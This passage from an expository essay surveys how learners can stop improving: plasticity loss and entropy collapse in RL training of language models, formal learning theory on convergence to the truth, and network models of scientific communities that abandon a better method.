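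But gradual change does not always protect a network. Dohare and colleagues also saw plasticity decline in a problem that changed one input bit at a time, though their network had only five hidden units.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Their models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then started again with the first. After each cycle, a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and the researchers measured how quickly its errors fell. All the models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. For a model with *P* parameters, not counting the table that represents tokens, the decline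 starts after about

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

language blocks. Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by about 77 per cent. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion, but both figures extrapolate far beyond the models tested. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes cannot be the whole cause.

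The measured effect was small, and the formula predicts when learning speed begins to fall, not when the model becomes unable to learn. The study also casts doubt on the earlier explanations. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while plasticity declined. In the 12-million-parameter model, plasticity kept falling after the share of inactive units had stopped rising. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that no single measure explains the loss.

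### Answers too rare to reward

A language model can also lose the ability to improve because it stops producing the answers it needs to learn from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each problem, often eight, and a program checks them. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers are wrong, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

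If the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If its probability is 0.000001, the chance is only 0.1 per cent. With unlimited tries and fixed probabilities, both answers would eventually appear. But suppose the model gets eight tries per round, and training on other problems reduces the probability of the correct answer by 10 per cent each round. For an answer that starts at 0.001, the probabilities over all tries then sum to only 0.08, so it fails the divergence test and has about an 8 per cent chance of ever appearing.

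Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly the range of answers narrows. Entropy is zero if the next token is certain and log 2, or about 0.69, if two tokens are equally likely. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without any measures to preserve entropy. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Performance *R* and entropy *H* closely followed the curve

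*R* = −*a* × exp(*H*) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Once entropy reaches zero, *R* cannot rise above *b* − *a*. For one family of models, the first 36 steps were enough to predict performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

Entropy falls when training reinforces choices that are already likely. Two answers with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent have an entropy of 0.33. Rewarding the common answer until its probability reaches 95 per cent lowers entropy to 0.20, while rewarding the rare one until it reaches 15 per cent raises entropy to 0.42. In general, the change in entropy is roughly proportional to minus the covariance between a choice's log-probability and how much training raises its score. In the experiments, the rewarded choices were mostly those the models were already likely to make, so entropy kept falling.

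Cui and colleagues therefore restrain the updates for the few tokens that contribute most to this covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, part of a training library's documentation, their better method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score across several benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model's by about 2 points. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a limited bonus for entropy, having found that rare solutions tend to appear when entropy is high.

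Cui and colleagues don't consider the ceiling intrinsic to reinforcement learning, and they note that other models and training data have shown different patterns. Narrowing may also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that more severe entropy collapse is associated with a poorer match between confidence and accuracy.

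### Whether the training adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. To see why *k* matters, suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.05 per try, and training raises this to 0.9 for one and lowers it to zero for the other.

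| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 45% |
| pass@100 | 99% | 50% |

In mathematics, programming and problems with images, Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with few tries, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries, *k*, grew. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. In a hard mathematics competition, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

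Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in one set, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The trained model's reduced entropy explains only part of the result. When they made its output more random to match the original's entropy, it still solved fewer problems than the original at large *k*. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, expanded the range of problems the model could solve, since it supplies answers the model would hardly ever produce itself.

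Critics have replied that the totals hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the overall score did not show the gain. Some of the apparent gains could be chance, since a correct answer with probability 0.001 fails to appear in 256 tries 77 per cent of the time. But when training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks also rose above the original model's level, which is harder to explain by chance.

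*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the original model rarely solves. In its simplified model, training can settle on a common wrong approach before a rare correct one appears. The paper's remedy preserves these rare solutions but does not find new ones.

Longer training can bring further progress. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its method penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy, and periodically resets that copy. But higher scores alone don't refute Yue and colleagues, whose experiments also showed a rise in pass@1. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. If practice on easier problems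 raises the probability of a hard answer from 0.000001 to 0.001, the expected number of tries falls from a million to a thousand.

Studies of the models' internals also differ in their findings. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both can be true, because training could build other features without changing that representation.

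The evidence therefore supports the claim that RLVR can add some abilities, but without safeguards it may remove more than it adds. Whether an ability counts as new depends partly on the number of tries. Raising a solution's probability from 0.000001 to 0.5 creates an ability for any practical purpose, even though the solution was possible before training.

### Agents that never stop searching

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a learner that stays able to change. It treats learning as switching among a set of fixed strategies, called a basis, such as all the ways of setting a network's weights. An agent stops learning if it reaches a point after which it behaves exactly like one member of the basis, whatever happens. A continual learning agent never reaches such a point. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning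 if *all* the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

In their example, an agent faces ten environments with different best policies. At each step the environment has a 0.1 per cent chance of switching, and the agent cannot observe the switch directly. Q-learning with a constant learning rate earned more reward than a version whose learning rate fell to zero.

The definition is weaker than it sounds because, like relative liveness, it requires only that the agent *could* still change after every possible history. Suppose an agent switches between two strategies only when it sees a signal, which appears with probability 1/*t*² at each step *t* from step 2 on, independently of the past. The agent qualifies because it can always still switch, but in half of all runs it never does. The definition also doesn't require the agent to search well. An agent that forever alternates between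 two slot machines qualifies if the basis consists of two strategies, always playing one machine and always playing the other.

Whether an agent has stopped also depends on the choice of basis, because adding the agent itself to the basis makes it count as having already stopped. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence but argue that computing resources and network design restrict the choice in practice.

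Searching forever can be expensive when the world doesn't change. Suppose a learner plays the slot machines that pay a dollar with probability 0.6 and 0.5. If it tries each 1,000 times and then sticks with the one that did better, it loses about 100 dollars over a million plays, compared with always playing the better machine. A learner that keeps choosing at random 15 per cent of the time loses about 7,500. But if the machines swap payout rates halfway through, the first learner loses another 50,000 dollars, while the second loses only a few hundred more, as long as its estimates favour recent results.

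Designers of neural networks often avoid this problem by fixing the weights once training ends. In the experiment with the walking robot and constant friction, stopping after 3 million steps would have prevented the collapse. But the robot that used continual backpropagation and a slight pull on the weights towards zero kept improving throughout the 50 million steps, so stopping early would have lost those gains.

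## Inquiry and convergence to the truth

A scientist who keeps testing hypotheses is like a learner that never stops exploring, but the scientist seeks a true answer instead of a reward. The claim that inquiry eventually reaches the truth is a liveness claim, and it holds only if the environment keeps supplying evidence.

### Peirce's long run and Reichenbach's wager

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, imagined an ancient Greek who has seen the tide rise every half-day and provisionally accepts that it always will. Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* quotes Peirce's justification that the Greek's method, if he persists in it, "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Lin argues that Peirce used "must" to mean that the method succeeds in every possible world compatible with what the inquirer takes for granted. A proof about a concurrent program has the same form,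 since it covers every run that the assumptions allow.

Hans Reichenbach used a similar idea in the 1930s to answer David Hume, who had argued that nothing justifies inferring the future from the past. Logic does not rule out a change in the course of nature, and defending such inferences by their past success already assumes that the future can be inferred from the past. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach accepts both points but denies that a justification has to show that the inference will succeed. A doctor who can say of a gravely ill patient that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation" has reason enough to operate.

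Reichenbach held that induction aims to find the value that the frequency of some event approaches in the long run. His "straight rule" uses the frequency observed so far as the estimate, so if 80 of the first 100 days were dry, it estimates 80 per cent. If the frequency has a limit, these estimates converge to it by definition. If there is no limit, no rule can find one, so the straight rule succeeds if any rule can.

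Some frequencies have no limit. Suppose it is dry for 1 day, rainy for 2, dry for 4, rainy for 8 and so on. The share of dry days swings between about two thirds and one third forever, although the weather is perfectly predictable. Reichenbach's remarks on clairvoyance suggest an answer. He would test a clairvoyant by induction, and one can test the doubling pattern the same way, by counting how often its predictions come true. That frequency has a limit of 100 per cent. But somebody has to think of the pattern first, and the straight rule does not help with that.

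Many other rules converge whenever the straight rule does. One such rule adds 20 percentage points to the observed frequency for the first million days and nothing after that. Reichenbach admitted that any rule whose correction goes to zero converges to the limit, and thought the choice among them was not very important. In *On Vindicating Induction*, Wesley Salmon tried to exclude the rival rules with two further conditions. Roughly, the estimates for all possible outcomes must add up to 100 per cent, and they must not depend on the language used to describe the outcomes. Adding 20 points to the estimates for both dry and rainy days violates the first condition because they then add up to 140 per cent.

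### Deciding a question in the limit

Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam extended the idea from frequencies to hypotheses of any kind (Schulte, *Means-Ends Epistemology*, 2001). His work and E. Mark Gold's in the 1960s gave rise to formal learning theory, which Kevin Kelly and others later developed. The theory is about which questions have a method that is sure to settle on the right answer. Suppose an inquirer makes an endless series of observations and answers yes or no to a hypothesis after each one. The inquirer settles on an answer if, from some point on, they always give it.

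- A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, finitely many observations eventually prove it.
- It is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations eventually disprove it.
- It is *verifiable in the limit* if some method settles on yes exactly when the hypothesis is true. When it is false, the method may keep switching forever.
- It is *refutable in the limit* if some method settles on no exactly when the hypothesis is false.
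- It is *decidable in the limit* if some method settles on the right answer in both cases.

"All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, because one white raven would disprove it, while no number of black ravens would prove it. In the terminology used for programs, a refutable hypothesis is a safety property of the sequence of observations.

The hypothesis is also decidable in the limit, by a method that outputs "yes" until a non-black raven is observed and "no" from then on. The method is right from the start if every observed raven is black, and otherwise from the first non-black one on. If no non-black raven ever appears, the inquirer never learns that the answer is final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the truth.

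This method works only if, when non-black ravens exist, someone eventually observes one. Suppose the only non-black raven lives on an island nobody visits. The observations are then the same as in a world where all ravens are black. Any method gives the same answers in both worlds, so it fails in one of them. Lin includes the assumption that rules this out in the statement of the problem, and Schulte similarly assumes that a particle sought by physicists does not stay hidden forever. Asking only about *observed* ravens avoids the assumption but changes the question. It is also not enough for a sighting to always remain possible, because its probability may shrink too fast to make an eventual sighting certain.

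Some scientific questions may have this problem. Clark Glymour argued that some possible arrangements of mental modules produce the same pattern of normal and impaired abilities, so no amount of such evidence can distinguish them. Jeffrey Bub replied that a complete set of observations would identify the modules under restrictive assumptions about how they connect.

### The demon and the swans

For some hypotheses, no method is sure to settle on the right answer, even when nothing is hidden. One example is the hypothesis that only finitely many swans in an endless series are black. It is verifiable in the limit by a method that outputs yes after each white swan and no after each black one. But a demon who chooses the swans can defeat any method that tries to decide it in the limit.

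The demon shows white swans until the method says yes, then black swans until it says no, then white swans again, and so on. There are three ways this can go:

- The method gets stuck on no. The demon then shows white swans forever, so only finitely many are black and the method has settled on an error.
- The method gets stuck on yes. The demon then shows black swans forever, and again the method has settled on an error.
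- The method never gets stuck, in which case it changes its mind forever.

If a method's answers depend only on the observations, anyone who knows the method can write out in advance a sequence of observations that makes it fail. The method therefore fails in some possible world even without a demon responding to its answers. Randomizing the answers does not help, although random forecasts can achieve calibration against a demon. If a random method settled on the right answer with probability one in every world, its probability of giving the right answer would approach 1. A deterministic method that always gave the more likely answer would then also succeed in every world, but by the earlier demon argument, no deterministic method can.

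Background knowledge can exclude the demon's sequence. Suppose the inquirer knows that all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Neither hypothesis is verifiable or refutable, because after 100 white swans and 50 black ones, for example, either group could be the exceptions. *Computational Epistemology* points out that one can still converge to the right answer to some such questions, in mathematics as well as empirical science.

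Here the inquirer can go through the list "at most 0 black", "at most 0 white", "at most 1 black", "at most 1 white" and so on, find the first claim the observations have not refuted, and adopt the hypothesis it belongs to. With 100 white and 50 black swans, that claim is "at most 50 black", so the inquirer says that almost all swans are white. Some claim on the list is true, and the observations eventually refute every false claim before it, so the inquirer settles on the right hypothesis.

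The same procedure works whenever each competing hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable claims joined by "or". A theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kelly shows that no other questions are decidable in this way. To see why, suppose a method always settles on the right hypothesis. Then a hypothesis *H* is true exactly when the method always answers *H* from the first observation onward, or from the second onward, or from the third onward, and so on. Each of these claims is refutable, because a single different answer disproves it.

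### Gold's languages

In 1967 Gold studied a learner that tries to identify a language from examples, where a language is a set of sentences. An adversary picks a language from a known collection and presents its sentences one at a time. It can use any order and repeat sentences, but it must eventually present every sentence in the language. The learner guesses a language after each sentence, and succeeds if from some point on its guess is right and never changes.

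If the collection consists of all languages with finitely many sentences, the learner can always guess the set of sentences it has seen so far. Once every sentence in the language has appeared, the guess stays right. If the adversary could withhold even one sentence, this learner might stay wrong forever.

Adding a single infinite language makes the task impossible. The adversary numbers the sentences 1, 2, 3 and so on, and repeats sentence 1 until the learner guesses the language that contains only sentence 1. It then repeats sentence 2 until the learner guesses the language with sentences 1 and 2, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the adversary repeats the same sentence forever, and the learner never identifies the finite language it is seeing. If the learner makes them all, every sentence appears, so the true language is the infinite one, and the learner keeps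 changing its guess forever.

*Language Generation in the Limit* notes that Gold's impossibility result covers even the regular languages, the simple ones that finite automata produce. Dana Angluin later characterised exactly which collections of languages can be learned. The main obstacle is that correct sentences can never refute a guess that is too large. In another of Gold's models, the learner is also told which sentences do *not* belong to the language. Every wrong guess then meets a counterexample, so the learner can work through a list of candidates, as with the swans.

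*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) drops the requirement that every sentence appears. The adversary can then prevent identification by repeatedly changing which language the examples seem to come from. Suppose, for example, that one language contains all whole numbers and another only the even ones. In Gold's model, the learner can identify the right language by guessing the even numbers until an odd one appears. If the adversary may leave out all the odd numbers, the learner may never be able to tell the two languages apart.

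### Buried secrets

Peirce also held that a true hypothesis is one that people would come to believe if they inquired long enough and well enough. The obvious counterexamples are facts that have left no evidence. Peirce raised this objection himself in 1878, giving as examples forgotten events, the lost books of the ancients and other "buried secrets". Later philosophers have asked how often Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945 or how many dinosaurs ever lived. If no inquiry could answer such a question, Peirce's view seems to imply that it has no true answer, which is hard to believe.

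Peirce replied that nobody can be sure what people will know in a few hundred years. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, retells Peirce's story about Auguste Comte, who gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something science could never discover. Shortly afterwards, the spectroscope let scientists read that composition from starlight. The story is a good reason not to declare a question hopeless, but it doesn't show that every question is answerable. Starlight was still arriving when people learned to interpret it, whereas the traces of a sneeze may be gone for good. Klemick, in *Of Hopes and Hinges*, adds that Peirce would have to justify the belief that inquiry could recover *all* lost facts, which is far stronger than refusing to declare any particular one unrecoverable.

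Peirce's claim is weaker than it may sound. Legg distinguishes "every question receives an answer at some time" from "at some time, every question has received an answer". The first doesn't imply the second, just as everyone having a father doesn't imply that somebody is everyone's father. Peirce needs only the first, so inquiry may go on forever.

Klemick defends a more modest position, also found in Peirce, on which inquirers *hope* that their question has an answer they can find. A whist player with three cards left may assume that the other cards are distributed in the one way that still lets her win the trick she needs. A general who must capture a position to save his country has to assume there is a way to do it. Neither has much evidence for the assumption, but both have good practical reasons to act on it.

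Hope does not always justify acting as if one will succeed. Klemick imagines a lottery with ten one-dollar tickets and a million-dollar prize. Buying a ticket is reasonable, but putting a deposit on a mansion before the draw is not. Starting an inquiry seems more like buying the ticket. This reply avoids the implausible claim about lost facts, but it no longer guarantees that inquiry will find the answer, only that it will if the evidence has not disappeared.

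### What a Bayesian must not rule out

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a Bayesian inquirer's probabilities for future events approach the true ones, with probability one, if the prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true hypothesis. A prior meets this condition if it contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true hypothesis itself some positive probability, however small.

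Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. An inquirer who gives this hypothesis a prior of 1 per cent, and gives the other 99 per cent to the coin being fair, typically needs about 13 tosses to consider the two equally likely. But an inquirer who considers only a fair coin and one with 60 per cent heads can never give heads a probability above 60 per cent, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero. No prior can include every possible truth. The theorem also concerns predictions, so it doesn't help an inquirer choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations, such as the two about the unvisited island.

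An inquirer could add new hypotheses as people think of them. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that this can prevent convergence even after somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. The inquirer still converges if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, since she is then an ordinary Bayesian with the truth on the list. But false hypotheses might keep arriving, each predicting tails for certain on the next toss of the 90-per-cent coin. If the inquirer gives each one a probability of 20 per cent when it arrives, her forecast for tails is at least 20 per cent infinitely often, when it should be 10 per cent.

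Limiting the *prior* probabilities of new hypotheses is not enough, because someone can tailor a hypothesis to data already collected. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the true hypothesis gives the exact sequence of results a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A new hypothesis designed to imply that sequence gives it a probability of 1. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis ends up more than 10²⁴ times as probable as the true one, whatever the true hypothesis's prior. It can then make a badly wrong prediction for the next toss. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that if such hypotheses keep arriving at long enough intervals, the forecasts never settle, even though the priors of the new hypotheses shrink towards zero.

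Their remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for data that arrived before it was proposed. The inquirer treats it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the inquirer did, and takes its prior from a limited reserve. Each newcomer with a share *p* multiplies the true hypothesis's weight by 1 − *p*, and the combined factor is the product from the divergence test. If the shares have a finite sum and none equals 1, this product is positive, so a grain of the truth remains and the forecasts for the next observation converge.

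This puts genuine discoveries at a disadvantage, because a new theory that explains a century of puzzling results gets no advantage from them and has to be tested on new data. That seems harsh, but a Bayesian who gives full credit for old data needs some other protection against hypotheses built to fit that data.

### Anything goes in the short run

Rudolf Carnap objected to Reichenbach that a guarantee about the long run does not determine what to believe now. A method could deny that all ravens are black after seeing each of the first trillion black ravens and still converge to the truth later. Since all the evidence anyone will ever have is finite, requiring only eventual convergence seems to permit any response to that evidence. Salmon concluded that convergence is not enough without separate rules of rational inference.

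Putnam's followers answer by adding further aims. One is to change one's mind as rarely as possible. Another, which Lin calls stability, is never to abandon the truth after reaching it. The table compares four methods for the raven question, all of which output "no" once a non-black raven appears.

| While all ravens so far are black, the method | Always settles on the truth? | Most changes of mind | Can it abandon the truth? |
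|---|---|---|---|
| says yes | yes | 1 | no |
| says no for the first thousand, then yes | yes | 2 | yes |
| gives no opinion for the first thousand, then says yes | yes | 1 | no |
| never gives an opinion | no | 0 | no |

Lin proves that a method for deciding whether all ravens are black cannot answer "no" after seeing only black ravens if it is to converge to the truth and be stable. If the ravens stay black, the method must eventually switch to "yes" in order to converge. But the next raven after the switch could be white. In that case "no" was true all along, and the method abandoned the truth by switching, which violates stability. A requirement on the whole run therefore restricts what the method may answer at a given point in it.

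Neither new aim rules out a method that gives no answer for the first thousand ravens, or the first trillion. Schulte therefore adds speed. A method is inefficient if another one settles on the truth at least as early in every possible world and earlier in some. Answering "yes" at once is better than waiting, because it is right sooner if all ravens are black and no later otherwise. Speed alone is not enough, since a method that starts with "no" is right earliest if a white raven exists. Together, speed and few changes of mind leave only the method that answers "yes" at once.

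The choice of aims matters more in Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. He called an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". If either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some unknown date, someone who predicts green until a blue emerald appears changes their mind at most once. Someone who predicts a switch to blue at the third emerald may have to change to "all green" when that emerald is green, and change again when a blue one appears. Minimising changes of mind therefore favours green, but stability, which requires never giving up a truth, does not, because a person can predict one switch after another and abandon each prediction only after it fails.

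Bounds on changes of mind can be useful in real science. Schulte analysed how physicists could infer conservation laws from the particle reactions they observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best method is to always assume the laws that rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible, and a physicist who follows it with *n* known particles changes their mind at most *n* times. No such bound exists for the swans with finitely many exceptions, because the demon can force any number of changes before settling on one colour.

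Lin argues more broadly that an inquirer should meet the highest standard achievable for the question at hand. The highest is *uniform* convergence, which requires the method to be right in every possible world after some fixed number of observations. This is impossible for the ravens, because the first white one may appear just after any given number of observations. Stable convergence is the next best standard. This argument gives a reason to accept a weak guarantee when no stronger one is available. However, Lin leaves open how to rank the standards in general, and the emeralds show that the ranking affects the advice.

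Some statistical questions allow a modified uniform promise. Peirce considered drawing balls at random, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. After 738 draws, the observed proportion has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within 5 percentage points of the true one, whatever the true proportion is. If at least one raven in a thousand is not black and each observation is an independent random draw, 2,995 observations give at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a counterexample. If non-black ravens can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed number of observations guarantees that chance.

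## Research communities that stop testing, and propaganda

Someone who counts ravens or swans gets new observations whatever they believe. Scientists usually have to produce their evidence by choosing which experiments to run, and few spend years on a method they consider inferior. A research community can therefore get stuck, like the greedy learner with two options, even if all its members report their results honestly.

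### Two treatments and a run of bad luck

In 1998 the economists Bala and Goyal published a model of people who learn from their neighbours' experience as well as their own. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied it to science in 2007. Suppose that doctors can use an old treatment, which works half of the time, or a new one. They know that the new treatment's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, for some small ε, but not which. Each doctor starts with some probability that the new treatment is better. Every round has three steps:

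1. Each doctor uses the treatment they think better on *n* patients.
2. Each doctor sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a communication network.
3. Each doctor updates their probability by Bayes' theorem.

After *s* successes and *f* failures with the new treatment, a doctor multiplies the odds that it is better by

((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(*s* − *f*).

Results with the old treatment carry no information about the new one, so they leave the odds unchanged.

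Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers who share all their results. The new treatment is better, but an experiment with it has a 40 per cent chance of a bad result. If it were worse, that chance would be 60 per cent, so each bad result multiplies the odds that it is better by 2/3. Two of the researchers start out favouring the new treatment, and both get a bad result.

| Probability at the start | Treatment used | Probability after both bad results |
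|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | old | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | old | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | new | 0.32 |
| 0.66 | new | 0.46 |

All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody gathers more evidence about the new one and the community never returns to it. This happens after a single round with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Weak fairness would require somebody to test the new treatment again, because testing it always remains possible, but these researchers always choose the treatment that looks best. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's bad result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

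There is no such trap if the new treatment is really worse. The doctors who favour it keep testing it until the evidence persuades them to stop, so the community always ends up with the right treatment.

### Why fewer links can help

Bala and Goyal proved that an infinite line of people who each see only their two immediate neighbours is certain to find the better option, under mild assumptions about their initial beliefs. If everyone also sees the results of a small "royal family", the community may not find it, because the family's unlucky results can mislead everyone at once.

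Zollman simulated finite communities of scientists choosing between two methods, with success rates of 50.1 and 50 per cent. Each scientist ran 1,000 trials per round. In a cycle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds one scientist whose results everyone sees, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. At every size he tried, scientists in the cycle found the better method most often and those in the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Among all possible networks of up to six scientists, those with fewer links tended to be more reliable. Removing any link would have disconnected four of the five most reliable networks, while the five fastest were complete or nearly complete.

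One can estimate how often a complete network fails. Everyone sees the same results, so the most optimistic scientist stays the most optimistic, and testing continues until she gives up. Suppose she gives the new method a probability of 0.9, so her odds against it are 1/9. If the method really is better, then however many results come in, her odds against it still average 1/9 over all possible runs. She gives up when they reach 1, which can happen in at most one run out of nine, since otherwise the average would exceed 1/9. When each round changes the odds only slightly, the chance is close to this limit. If *N* scientists start with random probabilities between 0 and 1, the failure rate is then about 1/(*N* − 1), or 20 per cent for six scientists and 11 per cent for ten. Larger communities do better because they are more likely to include a strong optimist.

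In a sparse network, different scientists see different results, so a string of bad results discourages only a few people. Zollman compared the complete network of six scientists with the most reliable one. After disappointing results, about four times as many scientists switched methods in the complete network as in the other. When only one scientist was still testing the better method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

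Stubbornness has a similar effect. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman let the scientists consider every possible success rate, so that their initial beliefs act like imagined earlier trials. Suppose the new method succeeds in 470 of 1,000 trials. A scientist who starts with the equivalent of 2 successes in 4 trials lowers the estimate from 50 to 47 per cent, but one who starts with the equivalent of 4,000 in 8,000 lowers it only to 49.7 per cent. If all the scientists are very stubborn, the complete network becomes the most reliable, because they need a lot of evidence to change their minds. Stubborn scientists in a cycle often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. A community needs *transient* diversity, in which its members disagree long enough to test both methods properly and then agree.

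### The ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach acid. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause. According to the usual account, researchers had dropped the bacterial hypothesis because of a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer. Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the kind that causes ulcers. Zollman suggests that the bacterial hypothesis might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study or found it convincing.

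Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether much interest in a bacterial cause of ulcers remained by 1954. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Doctors were also interested in stress, and had an operation that reduced acid and seemed to work. The search doesn't cover other languages or funding applications, and it doesn't establish when or why interest in bacteria faded. But it is strong evidence that Palmer's study was not the main cause of that decline.

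The case still shows that a community can neglect a correct hypothesis for decades, but it is poor evidence that too much communication was to blame. Radomski and colleagues add that sharing a flawed study widely also makes it more likely that somebody notices the flaw, which the model leaves out. Earlier researchers had warned about the method in a paper that Palmer cited. Evidence also stops arriving in the model, whereas researchers kept finding bacteria in stomachs, even after 1954, but did not consider them a cause of ulcers.

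### How hard the problem has to be

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with other settings. With six scientists, the cycle's advantage shrank to about 2 percentage points when the new method's success rate was 51 per cent, and effectively disappeared from 53 per cent upwards. The advantage shrinks because misleading results become rare as the success rate rises. At a success rate of 50.1 per cent, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 trials contain more failures than successes. That share falls to about 25 per cent at a success rate of 51 per cent, and to less than 3 per cent at 53 per cent.

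Larger experiments and larger communities also reduce the advantage. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the cycle in this model, so their objection concerns the size of the effect. They also point out that a community can't know in advance whether it is in the range where sparse communication helps, since it is still trying to measure the difference between the methods. When evidence is scarce, ignoring colleagues' results seems especially wasteful. They recommend collecting more data or having scientists sometimes test a method they don't currently favour.

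Small differences can matter. A treatment that saves one more patient in a hundred is worth finding, so the difficult range may include many important questions. But the advice to communicate less also depends on how scientists behave. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, the complete network does better than the cycle if scientists explore enough on their own. Zollman now concludes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that a network's structure has no simple relationship to its members' beliefs.

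### Keeping several methods in use

Limiting communication is difficult, because scientists want others to read their work and science depends on open results. But it can be useful for a short time. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole separately before comparing them, so that one team's errors could not influence the others. Bias and mutual distrust also slow agreement, but nobody would want to encourage them, and when they are strong they can make disagreement permanent.

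It is more practical for funding bodies to spend most of their money on the methods that look best and a small part on others. If experts disagree about which proposals are promising, a lottery among the acceptable ones can prevent the most popular approach from winning every time. Laboratories with specialised equipment can't easily change direction, so long-term grants may be needed to keep an unpopular line of research alive. Researchers who take it on risk their careers and should get something in return. In medicine, this approach has an ethical limit, because doctors shouldn't give patients a treatment they believe is inferior. But where doctors disagree, each group can test the treatment it prefers.

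Exploration also affects how scientists should respond to disagreement. Many philosophers think that people who disagree with an equally competent colleague should move towards the colleague's view. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues tested this in *The Mix Matters* (2025) with groups of 3 to 12 scientists who saw all of each other's results. Some groups also averaged their estimates after every round, while in others the scientists kept their own.

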